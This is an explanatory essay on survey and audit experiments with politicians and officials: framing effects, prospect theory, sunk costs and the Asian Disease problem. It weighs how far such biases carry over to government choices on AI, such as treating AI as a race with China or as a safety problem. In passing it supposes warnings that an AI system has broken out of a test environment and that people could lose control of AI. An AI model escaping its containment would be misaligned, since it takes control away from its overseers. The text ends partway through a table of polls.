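# What experiments on officials' biases imply for government judgments of AI risk

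## The experiments on officials and the argument from them to AI policy

Political scientists and psychologists run experiments on officials to learn how people in government make decisions. The participants include elected politicians, civil servants, diplomats and military officers. Researchers give them a problem or a piece of evidence, change one feature of it at random, and see whether their answers change. For decades many scholars of international relations dismissed the method as too costly, difficult or risky (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund 2021, *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*), but a growing number now use it. Some of these experiments have found that politicians' appetite for risk shifts with the wording of a problem, that politicians keep backing programmes because of what those programmes have already cost, and that officials of several kinds make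 regular errors with evidence and probabilities.

Governments are meanwhile making decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to systems that people can no longer control. Officials may well misjudge AI in some of the ways they misjudge the problems in a questionnaire, but reaching that conclusion takes several steps, and the experiments provide evidence for only one of them.

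### What a survey experiment measures

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant one of two or more versions of a questionnaire. In most of these experiments, participants read a vignette, a short invented scenario that is identical across versions except for one element, and then state a choice or a judgment.

Heidi Hardt ran a survey experiment at NATO to learn what leads officials to share or withhold what they know about the alliance's past strategic mistakes. Over six months, she met individually with ambassadors, secretariat staff and senior military representatives, who each spent about five minutes on a paper questionnaire. In her two treatments, this knowledge came from either the NATO secretariat or the United States government. Officials were less likely to share it when it came from the United States.

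Hardt could attribute this to the source because she had randomly assigned what each official read. If she had only asked officials where they usually get such knowledge and how much of it they share, those who rely on American sources might have shared less because they came from particular countries, held higher rank or were more cautious by temperament. Random assignment produces groups with, on average, the same mix of people, so a gap between their answers can come only from the element the researcher changed or from chance. Chance matters less as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap it would commonly produce.

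The same point in symbols: official *i* has two possible answers, Yᵢ(1) after reading the version with the changed element and Yᵢ(0) after reading the version without it. The effect on that one person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe it, since each official reads only one version. The average over all officials, however, splits into two parts:

average treatment effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

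Because officials are randomly assigned to read either the original vignette or a version with one element changed, each group's mean answer estimates what the mean would be if all the officials had read that version. The difference between the two means estimates the treatment effect, which is the average change in answers caused by changing that element. This average can be near zero even if officials' answers shifted in opposite directions, and a large effect does not identify which officials' answers changed.

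Researchers often give the same questionnaire to members of the public, and here two quite different findings are easy to confuse. Imagine that NATO officials are readier than ordinary citizens to pass on knowledge of past errors, whichever source it came from. That is a group difference, a gap between the average answers of two sets of people. Nobody assigned the participants at random to be officials or citizens, so the gap may reflect age, education, the job, or the sort of person who seeks the job. It also leaves open whether the source sways either group. The reverse can happen too: officials and citizens might give the same answers on average while the source moves one group and leaves the other alone. To find out whether officials are more *susceptible* than citizens, a researcher has to compare the two treatment effects:

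(officials' answers with the element − officials' answers without it) − (citizens' answers with the element − citizens' answers without it)

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, gathered parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens and compared the treatment effects in the two groups. According to Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, the effects differed significantly in only a small minority of cases. Samples of officials tend to be small and can miss real differences, so this does not prove that officials and citizens respond alike. But an argument about AI policy requires only that officials show the effect, even if they are no worse than the public. If citizens show it too, handing the decision to a citizens' panel would not solve the problem.

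### Why researchers want officials, and how they reach them

Much of the experimental work in international relations has used students and paid online volunteers, who are far easier to recruit than officials. Some researchers ask these participants to imagine themselves in office, a practice Dietrich and colleagues criticise. They cite a study by Jonathan Renshon and Kertzer in which citizens who took on a leader's role became more hawkish if they were hawks and more dovish if they were doves. In another study, students played a senior foreign policy adviser to the US president and recommended how to fund international organisations, knowing little beyond whether the United States and the other members agreed. Disagreement led the students to recommend tighter restrictions, which Dietrich and colleagues find unsurprising in people facing such a choice for the first time with so little information.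 They would have preferred participants from the US Treasury or the State Department.

Researchers disagree about how experience affects judgment. Dietrich and colleagues draw on research which holds that experienced decision makers choose better rules of thumb and are less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts may forecast no better than anyone else. The most direct evidence on politicians comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), in which Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with people outside politics. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to common decision-making biases as other people.

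Officials also have reputations to protect, so on sensitive questions an experiment can get closer to the truth than an interview. Haley Swedlund studied whether foreign aid agencies would really suspend aid to a repressive government, and few officials would admit to a stranger that their agency would not. She used a list experiment, in which participants report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random part of the sample gets a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with it. A large share of the senior donor officials she surveyed in sub-Saharan Africa believed that their agency would keep paying after severe repression, including the suspected assassination of opposition leaders, so long as the recipient government complied in other ways.

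Getting officials to take part is laborious. Interviewers go to parliaments and ministries and sit with politicians while they answer. Researchers can reach a whole class of mid-career military officers at once in staff colleges, where the officers prepare for higher command. To reach large numbers of legislators, researchers usually use post or email and send repeated reminders. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, report response rates from about one in ten in some mail or online surveys of American legislators to nine in ten in a few studies of members of parliament. Interviews get higher response rates than online surveys, and Belgian politicians respond far more readily than Canadian or French ones. A study with a low response rate can still be sound if those who answer resemble those who do not. In a test on US state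 legislators, postal and internet surveys both produced representative samples, although far fewer people answered online. But having fewer participants limits how many elements a researcher can vary at once.

*Elite Experiments* (2021), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, says that recruitment is helped by assurances of anonymity and ethics approval and a clear account of what participants stand to gain. Anonymity limits what researchers can report. Swedlund had to promise not to identify her respondents' agencies, although the samples from each agency were in any case too small for her to compare them. Money is a difficult incentive to use because anti-corruption rules forbid many officials to accept it. In one experiment, politicians instead chose a charity, and the researchers paid that. Most experiments on politicians attach no reward or penalty to their answers. Heads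 of government are nearly always out of reach, so researchers use advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior officers as substitutes.

Audit studies avoid some of these problems by not asking officials for permission. A researcher might pose as a constituent, write to officials and record who replies. Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, combined randomised trials of how officials respond to the public. She defined officials broadly, from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats, whether elected, appointed or in the civil service. Such trials can show how officials behave in their ordinary work, but they involve deception, and some of the researchers whom Vis and Stolwijk surveyed thought that nobody should conduct them. They are also much better for studying how officials answer letters than how they decide on war or technology policy, for which vignettes remain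 the main tool.

### When a departure counts as a bias

A treatment effect shows bias only if the officials' answers violate a standard of correct judgment. Hardt suggests that the NATO officials held back because the United States had politicised intelligence before, notably on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. If so, they were giving less weight to a source that had misled them, which many people would call good judgment.

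For some tasks, logic determines what counts as an error. When two vignettes describe identical options and outcomes in different words, officials should make the same choice in both, so a researcher can detect an error without deciding which option is better. Money that no choice can recover should not affect a decision. A table of figures has a correct reading whether or not the reader's party likes it. Forecasts are harder to judge, because a single event cannot show that a forecast of seventy per cent was wrong. With many forecasts, however, a researcher can check whether the events that officials called seventy per cent likely happened about seven times in ten.

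Other questions have no such standard. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) notes that rational choice theory can tell people how to act consistently with their beliefs but not how to form those beliefs. He is arguing against sceptics who think that uncertainty in world politics defies assessment. In its extreme form, he observes, their position would mean that nobody could call any decision irrational, since any choice could be defended as pursuing a good enough chance of a good enough result. There is likewise no agreed probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so an official is not biased merely for thinking it tiny or large. But an official who dismisses a risk of one in twenty and is alarmed by a risk of fifty in a thousand has made an error, because the two risks are equal.

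The standard also depends on whose goals count. Politicians in democracies need to be re-elected, so a minister who keeps a failing project going to save her career may be acting rationally in her own interest while wasting public money. It is fair to call her decision biased only if the stated aim was to do what is best for the programme or the public. Logic also doesn't settle how an official should react to a description that stresses one danger over another, because a change of emphasis can convey new information. This complicates most claims about the "race" with China.

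### The argument in three premises

The reasoning that leads from experiments on officials to a forecast about AI policy, with B standing for any effect that qualifies as a bias, runs as follows:

Premise 1: Officials show effect B in experiments.

Premise 2: A given AI decision has the structure of the task that produced B.

Premise 3: Nothing in real government removes or reverses B.

Conclusion: B will distort that decision.

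The experiments are direct evidence only about premise 1. For elected politicians, much of the support for it comes from Sheffer and colleagues' findings on sunk costs, attachment to the status quo and the framing of risks. Evidence about members of parliament does not necessarily apply to generals or civil servants, so the premise has to name a group. Transfer, the step from an experimental result to a claim about government decisions, depends on the other two premises. Premise 2 is that the decision resembles the experimental task. To check this, one lists the features of the task that made B appear and looks for them in the decision. Critics reply that real choices about AI rarely come with fixed options and known odds. Premise 3 is about institutions, and the obvious objection is that advisers, committees and elections can keep one person's error from becoming government policy.

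The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but the size of the distortion would still be unknown. Someone who is certain of premise 1, gives premise 2 even odds, and gives premise 3 even odds if premise 2 is true should put the chance that all three are true at one in four. More experiments of the same type would not raise that figure, because the doubt is about premises 2 and 3.

In the last months of 2026, governments faced three decisions that are good tests of the argument. The first is whether to treat AI as a race, where the main danger is falling behind, or as a safety problem, where it is harm from the systems themselves. Asked in September whether he would support slowing AI development over cybersecurity and safety fears, US President Donald Trump gave China as his reason, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).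 The second is how to respond to warnings of a catastrophe that may be unlikely. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute said that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, but that it and its staff "remain highly uncertain" about this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The third is whether to keep paying for large national AI programmes. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a US effort to speed up science with AI, and a year after its launch its director was arguing for more money, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A request for more money is not in itself a sign of bias, and the case for continuing depends on what the programme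 can still achieve.

People already argue from psychology to AI policy, usually without setting out their premises. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, for example, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, discusses the common objection that the United States cannot slow its AI development because China would catch up. She calls it "less of a capability problem than a psychological one" and argues that fear of losing leads people to believe selective evidence that confirms the fear. This is a claim of motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already favours. She can test this claim against evaluations over the past year, which have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones.

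But the people she criticises reply that China may have strengths the benchmarks miss. That could be an excuse or ordinary caution, and their words alone aren't enough to tell which. An experiment could help by giving officials the same evidence about Chinese AI with and without a reason to fear the result. Even a clear finding would establish only the first premise.

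## Gains, losses and risk taking by elected politicians

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a decision maker values each possible outcome, multiplies each value by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory as an alternative description of how people actually choose. Its central idea, which Vieider and Vis (2019) call reference dependence in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, is that people value outcomes as changes from a reference point, the position they treat as neutral, rather than by where they end up. A minister who expected a budget of £100 million and receives £90 million may feel that she has lost £10 million, even if she had only £80 million the year before. Her reference point is the budget she expected, but another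 minister's might be last year's budget or a rival department's.

In prospect theory, people also tend to avoid risk when they face gains and take risks when they face losses, a pattern psychologists call the reflection effect. Someone who prefers a certain £500 to an even chance of £1,000 will often choose an even chance of losing £1,000 over a certain loss of £500, because by gambling she might lose nothing.

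The pattern reverses when probabilities are small, because people give small chances too much weight. They seek risk over gains when they buy lottery tickets, and avoid risk over losses when they buy insurance. Evidence for this half of the theory is weaker. Oliver writes in *Reflecting on reflection* that controlled tests of the full pattern are scarce and their results mixed. In his own work with money, people's choices fitted the theory well at high probabilities, but he found no strong general support for it at low ones.

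### The Asian Disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman published a problem that separates the effect of wording from the effect of outcomes. As Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014) retells it, an exotic disease is going to kill 600 people, and there are two ways to respond. Half the participants read the options as gains:

- With the first programme, 200 people will be saved.
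- With the second, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

The other half read them as losses:

- With the first programme, 400 people will die.
- With the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die, so the two versions describe the same programmes and outcomes in different words. This is called equivalence framing. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a participant can reasonably choose either. But she would be inconsistent if she chose the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other.

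A simple formula shows how a reference point produces the switch. Let the value of gaining *x* lives be √x and the value of losing *x* lives be −λ√x, where λ is above 1, so losses weigh more than gains. The square root captures diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the first hundred deaths matter more to people than the sixth hundred. It keeps the arithmetic easy, but it bends more sharply than the curves researchers fit to real choices.

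Under the gain wording, the reference point is that everyone dies, and each life saved is a gain:

certain programme: √200 ≈ 14.1

gamble: ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

Under the loss wording, the reference point is that nobody dies, and each death is a loss:

certain programme: −λ√400 = −20λ

gamble: ⅔ × −λ√600 ≈ −16.3λ

The certain programme has the higher value in the first case and the gamble in the second. People gamble in the second case because each further death adds less to the perceived loss than the one before. Loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses, does not explain the choice, since λ multiplies both sides of the comparison. Loss aversion matters when a gamble could leave people either above or below the reference point, and it then makes them more cautious. With λ at 2, a coin toss to win or lose £100 has a value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so the person declines it.

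The two wordings arguably give readers slightly different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. A participant might take it to mean at least 200, which would be a good reason to find the certain programme more attractive in the gain version. The problem may therefore overstate how far people break the rules of logic, though officials who read a one-sided figure in a briefing would face the same ambiguity.

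### Members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel

In 2014 Sheffer and colleagues gave the problem to 154 members of parliament (82 Belgians, all from Flanders, 43 Canadians and 29 Israelis) and, in online surveys, to 1,557 citizens of the same places. The percentages below are estimates of the share who chose the gamble, taken from the paper's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

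| | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 |
| Belgian members | 41% | 83% | 42 |
| Belgian citizens | 32% | 74% | 42 |
| Canadian members | 34% | 79% | 45 |
| Canadian citizens | 37% | 72% | 35 |
| Israeli members | 53% | 69% | 16 |
| Israeli citizens | 39% | 66% | 27 |

Most of the politicians who read the gain wording chose the certain programme, and a large majority of those who read the loss wording chose the gamble. No politician read both versions, so the researchers cannot tell which ones would have switched. But if the loss wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 percentage points, then at least 39% of politicians, give or take sampling error, would have chosen the certain programme under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

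The loss wording raised the share choosing the gamble by 39 points among politicians and 35 among citizens, a difference well within chance. In the statistical model, it multiplied the odds of choosing the gamble by about 5.6 for politicians and 4.3 for citizens, but with so few politicians, the true multiple for them could plausibly be from under 3 to nearly 12. The experiment strongly supports the conclusion that the wording affects members of parliament, but it provides only weak evidence on whether they are more susceptible than citizens.

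The Israeli results alone provide almost no evidence, because only 29 participants were divided between the two wordings. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 74% for the gain version and from 38% to 91% for the loss version. These results are consistent with an effect as large as the Belgian one or with no effect.

The Canadian sample has a different weakness. The Conservatives, then in government, held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but made up only a third of the participants, while the opposition New Democrats made up half. This matters because the ministers who decide on AI come from governing parties. Nothing in the results suggests that government members respond differently to the wording, but a difference would be hard to detect in the Canadian data.

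Politicians also chose the gamble more often overall, 63% against 54% for citizens, with the two wordings weighted equally. This difference could reflect who becomes a politician, since members of parliament are older than the average voter and more often male. The researchers therefore matched citizens to politicians by age and gender and compared the raw shares. In Belgium, 56% of politicians and 57% of the matched citizens chose the gamble. The share was higher among politicians by two points in Canada and eleven in Israel. These figures don't consistently show that politicians have a greater taste for risk.

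Sheffer and colleagues also varied how accountable the vignette made the politician for the choice. In the low-accountability version, 60% of politicians chose the gamble, compared with 54% in the high-accountability version, a difference that chance could easily produce. Politicians in the high-accountability version gambled less often in Belgium (45% compared with 65%), more often in Canada (68% compared with 52%) and about as often in Israel. The opposite effects in Belgium and Canada could have cancelled out in the total, but the national samples are too small to show that either is real.

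### American local politicians and Dutch members of parliament

In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) found clearer evidence on accountability with a larger sample of 440 serving municipal politicians across the United States. The politicians answered a modified version of the problem, and the gain and loss wordings again changed how much risk they would take. The researchers reminded some of them that the choice was public and could affect them at the next election. Those politicians took more risk than the ones who were not reminded.

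The reminder about voters increased risk taking only among politicians who intended to run again. That fits an electoral explanation, since such a reminder should matter little to someone who is leaving. But Sheffer and Loewen could not randomly assign the wish to run again. Politicians who have it may also be younger or more ambitious, and either trait might make them respond to public scrutiny. The effect of the reminder is therefore more certain than the reason only one group reacted.

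In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2016) tested Dutch members of parliament on well-known choices between gambles, with incentives attached, and on new, hypothetical political scenarios. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than a comparison group of students did. *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, by Vis and Stolwijk, adds that the politicians showed the reflection effect as the students did, but were less inclined to give too much weight to very small chances and too little to very large ones.

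The Dutch sample had only 46 members, according to Weinberg (2022) in *Feelings of trust, distrust and risky decision-making in political office*. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero report similar results from an earlier experiment with 32 Spanish politicians. These politicians violated expected utility theory, but they were less cautious than students about gains and less inclined to take risks when facing losses.

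Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to these effects as other people, while Linde and Vis find them somewhat less prone. The comparison groups may account for part of this difference, since the first team used representative samples of adults and the second used students. The tasks also differ. In choices between gambles for money, gains and losses are different outcomes, so it isn't illogical to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. In the Asian Disease problem, the outcomes are identical and only the wording changes. Politicians could therefore be slightly more consistent than students when choosing between gambles for money and still be as easily swayed by wording as the average voter.

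The results also differ on accountability, which had no clear effect on the 154 members of parliament but increased risk taking among the 440 American local politicians. The American result deserves more weight for local politicians because the sample is nearly three times as large. It may not hold for national legislators, whose answers in Belgium and Canada went in opposite directions.

Elections may also affect what politicians count as a loss. Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy in setting their participants' reference point. A minister might then treat a policy that improves on the present as a loss because it will cost her party seats. Weinberg, who ran three experiments with more than 100 national politicians in Britain, Canada and South Africa, calls the Dutch evidence on this preliminary. He too found a reflection effect, and it varied with how much the politicians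 felt the public trusted or distrusted them. He had expected those who felt distrusted to avoid risk because they would anticipate blame, and those who felt trusted to take more risk because they could hope for forgiveness. The politicians already had these feelings before the experiments, so the differences may be due to something else, such as having a safe seat.

### One AI policy choice in two wordings

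Here is an invented illustration of how the same effect could arise in AI policy. Ninety allied governments are about to choose an AI supplier for their public services. Each will buy either from the cabinet's own country or from China, and if the cabinet does nothing, all ninety will buy from China. The cabinet can release its country's newest model after full safety testing, or release it at once and risk a public failure. An adviser could describe the options as gains:

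- With full testing, 30 governments will buy from us.
- With immediate release, there is a one-third chance that all 90 will buy from us and a two-thirds chance that none will.

Or the adviser could describe them as losses:

- With full testing, 60 governments will buy from China.
- With immediate release, there is a one-third chance that none will buy from China and a two-thirds chance that all 90 will.

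The two descriptions are logically equivalent. If ministers answered as the members of parliament did in 2014, about four in ten would favour immediate release after reading the first and eight in ten after reading the second. The adviser's choice of description would therefore determine whether a majority of the cabinet favoured release.

Ministers would already have opinions about China and safety testing, as nobody does about an imaginary disease, and these might outweigh the framing effect or add to it. An adviser can easily guard against the framing effect by stating both the gain and the loss in each outcome, for example that 30 governments will buy from us and 60 from China.

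### Whether fear of losing to China makes officials reckless

Commentators often argue from results like these that officials who fear losing to China will take reckless risks by deploying AI quickly, on the grounds that people gamble to avoid losses and falling behind China is a loss. The illustration above seems to support this argument only because it assumes which outcome officials treat as the reference point and which option is the gamble.

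The reference point can change while the options stay the same. Full testing still wins 30 governments for certain, and immediate release still has a one-third chance of winning 90. The square-root formula above, with λ at 2, gives the following predictions.

| Number of governments that officials treat as the neutral point | Value of full testing | Value of immediate release | Predicted choice |
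|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (they expected China to win them all) | 5.5 | 3.2 | Full testing |
| 30 (they already have 30 customers to keep) | 0 | −4.7 | Full testing |
| 90 (they regard all 90 as rightfully theirs) | −15.5 | −12.6 | Immediate release |

Officials in the middle row fear losing to China too, since they have 30 customers and could end up with none. That fear leads them to choose testing, because immediate release risks customers they already have, and loss aversion gives losses twice the weight of gains. On this account, we would expect caution from a country that is ahead and wants to protect its lead, and gambling from one that thinks it has already fallen behind or whose officials will accept nothing short of total dominance. Evaluations over the past year have placed American models ahead of Chinese ones, so anyone who applies the inference to Washington has to show that American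 officials measure themselves against something higher than their current lead.

Fast deployment also isn't necessarily the gamble, which in prospect theory is the option with the wider spread of outcomes. Suppose, in another invented case, that officials expect AI-assisted attacks to breach 600 of 900 hospital networks if every country keeps developing AI at its present pace. An international pause would be expensive and would have a one-third chance of holding and preventing every breach, and a two-thirds chance of failing, in which case attackers would breach all 900. Officials who take a year without breaches as their neutral point face a certain loss if they carry on and a gamble if they negotiate a pause. The tendency to gamble over losses, which favoured immediate release in the contracts example, favours the pause here.

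Both losses can lead to either policy:

| What officials count as the loss | The more certain option | The gamble | Policy that the gamble favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and influence going to China | Release after testing, and concede some customers | Immediate release that may fail publicly | Faster deployment |
| Customers and influence going to China | Keep racing, and see the lead shrink at a known rate | A joint pause that China may break | A pause |
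| Harm from AI systems | Carry on, and accept a known level of harm | A costly international pause that may collapse | A pause |
| Harm from AI systems | Slow down at home, and accept the harm that remains | Rapid deployment of an untested AI defence | Faster deployment |

If officials think a disaster from AI is unlikely but terrible, prospect theory predicts that they will overweight the small chance and accept a certain loss to remove it, as people do when they insure a house. A slowdown at home with known losses would then appeal to them as the safe option. Vis and Kuijpers (2018) point out in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making* that applications to foreign policy typically ignore the weighting of probabilities, although it is a crucial part of the theory.

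They also discuss how to set the reference point when a decision has several kinds of outcome, as is usual in foreign policy. AI policy is at least as complicated. Fast deployment may be safe for a country's commercial position but risky for its hospitals. If votes are the main reference point for politicians, as Linde and Vis suggest, a leader who is trailing in the polls may gamble and one who is comfortably ahead may not. Whether the gamble means speeding up or slowing down deployment will depend on what voters want.

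This flexibility makes it easy to explain a decision after the fact. When Trump cited China in September in answer to a question about slowing AI, an analyst could say that he saw a slower pace as a certain loss and carrying on as the gamble. The same description would fit a president who had calmly weighed the risks and thought the lead worth them. To predict a choice with prospect theory, a researcher has to establish the reference point and the spread of outcomes before seeing the choice. She could ask officials what result they would consider breaking even with China. A better method would be to tell a random half of them that the government's goal is parity and the other half that it is dominance, then give everyone the same two options. Calling AI policy a race may also shift the reference point, though the label also implies something about what matters.

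Officials who choose the gamble in the Asian Disease problem are not necessarily reckless, because both programmes save the same number of people on average. A reckless official would accept a gamble with worse average results for some chance of avoiding the loss altogether. Under the square-root formula, for example, someone facing 400 certain deaths would accept up to an 82% chance of 600 deaths, which means about 490 deaths on average, 90 more than the certain option. The original problem offers only gambles with equal averages, so the answers of the Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians don't show how many extra deaths, if any, they would have risked.

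## Describing AI as a race or as a safety problem

The Asian Disease problem is an example of equivalence framing because its two versions differ only in wording. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives another example, in which a politician can state how many families lose their homes each day or each year.

The descriptions of AI that officials hear usually differ in content as well as wording. If one adviser tells a minister that Chinese companies are catching up and another tells her that an AI system has broken out of a test environment, they have given her different facts. This is emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses one aspect of an issue over another and may also convey different information. Druckman (2001) observes in *Implications of Framing Effects* that scholars use the word "frame" so widely that it seldom has a precise definition. This makes it easy to wrongly cite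 experiments on lives saved and lives lost, which describe the same outcomes in different words, as evidence that talk of an AI race misleads officials.

Members of Congress have described AI in both ways. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, sorted 1,477 messages about AI that members posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He counted 417 that stressed innovation, 413 that stressed ethics and social harm, and 187 that used a competition frame, in which losing an AI contest to China threatens the economy and national security. He notes that a frame specifically about AI safety has since become more popular.

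### When a change of emphasis leads to an error

People who call AI a race generally believe that China is close behind, that the leader will gain a lasting advantage and that safety rules slow a country down. People who call it a safety problem generally believe that developers can't reliably control their systems, that failures could do great harm and that rules or a slower pace would prevent some of them. Evidence can support or undermine all of these claims, so an official who changes her mind after hearing one of them may simply have learned something.

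Imagine a legislator who is deciding whether to support slower AI development. She thinks a slowdown would cut the chance of a severe AI accident from 10% to 6% and raise the chance that her country loses its lead from 20% to 30%. She regards the accident as three times as bad as losing the lead. If losing the lead counts as 1, then:

benefit of slowing = (0.10 − 0.06) × 3 = 0.12

cost of slowing = (0.30 − 0.20) × 1 = 0.10

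She supports the slowdown until an adviser shows her evidence that Chinese laboratories are closer than she thought. She raises her estimate from 30% to 35%, which brings the cost to 0.15, so she now opposes the slowdown. Her reasoning is sound, though she might have been wrong to trust the evidence.

But suppose the adviser told her only things she already knew, and she changed her mind because talk of a race had made her stop thinking about accidents. Her probabilities and values would be the same as before, so her answer should be too. The change would be an error by her own standards. She might also decide on reflection that an accident is only twice as bad as losing the lead, which lowers the benefit to 0.08. It is hard to say whether that is a bias, because logic doesn't determine how bad an outcome is.

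If a researcher found that describing AI as a race made legislators less willing to slow it, all three explanations would fit the result. To tell the explanations apart, she could give every legislator the same facts about both dangers, vary only the heading and the order, and ask them to estimate probabilities as well as make a choice. If the effect remained, it would be much better evidence of bias.

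### Emails to more than 7,300 state legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing these descriptions on officials. In late 2021, in a preregistered study with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails contained information about AI and an invitation to a webinar for state legislators.

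The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. The emails differed in how they tried to interest the reader (with a story, expert information or, as the control, only background on the think tank) and in whether they emphasized technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

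Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. They conclude from the small gap that stories are as effective as expert information. The ethical emphasis engaged offices as much as the economic one. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more resources and in states with less experience of AI policy.

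The 28% and 34% are relative increases. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 67 in 1,000, so a large percentage increase can mean few additional offices.

A click shows that someone in the office, either the legislator or a member of staff, wanted to see more. The legislator may have agreed with the email, doubted it or needed material for a hearing. Attending a webinar is better evidence of interest because it takes more effort, but it doesn't show what the person thinks about regulation. In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive". That goes beyond what they measured, because they would have counted a click the same way whether the China story had turned the legislator against regulation or the legislator had found it alarmist and wanted to check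 it.

The experiment shows that offices were as willing to look at material on ethics as at material on competition. It doesn't show that emphasising either topic changes the policies officials favour, or that officials respond irrationally to the emphasis. Its ethical emails also covered harms like wrongful arrest, which are quite different from AI systems escaping human control.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a December 2021 survey of the same population of legislators. Of those invited, 129 offices, or about 2%, took part. Asked to choose between two views, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The other view was that AI's benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Everyone read the same question, so the result measures opinion, not a framing effect. The question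 did not mention China, and legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in its risks.

Researchers know little about officials' general opinions on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, cites only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that shows officials messages about AI.

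Researchers could adapt the design of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss human extinction.

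Anyone who repeated this with legislators would have to choose the texts carefully, because a legislator who read all of Aschenbrenner's essay would see AI described as both a safety problem and a race. The essay calls for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

### Messages and polls about the public

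In 2019 the research organisation GovAI published an experiment that tested messages about an AI arms race on ordinary Americans. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official. The other two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

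Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the article with the Musk quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect.

This is weak evidence that race messages don't work, because the introduction had already told everyone, including the control group, that a race was under way. The single effect may also be partly luck. GovAI compared three articles on two questions, which makes six tests. If none of the articles had an effect and each test had a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about one in four.

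Many participants did not treat cooperation and investment in military AI as alternatives, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was only −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. Officials may be similar, since Kertzer found that messages seldom affect political elites and citizens in significantly different ways, but nobody has run GovAI's experiment on officials.

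Respondents to newer polls had to make the choice that GovAI's participants could avoid. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey by Swartz's own polling company, Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September poll by the news outlet Politico. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) covers a spring poll that separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who do not. An older survey, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry, did not mention China in its question about safety rules.

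| Source | Choice that respondents faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if this could cede the lead in AI to China | A majority for stricter rules |
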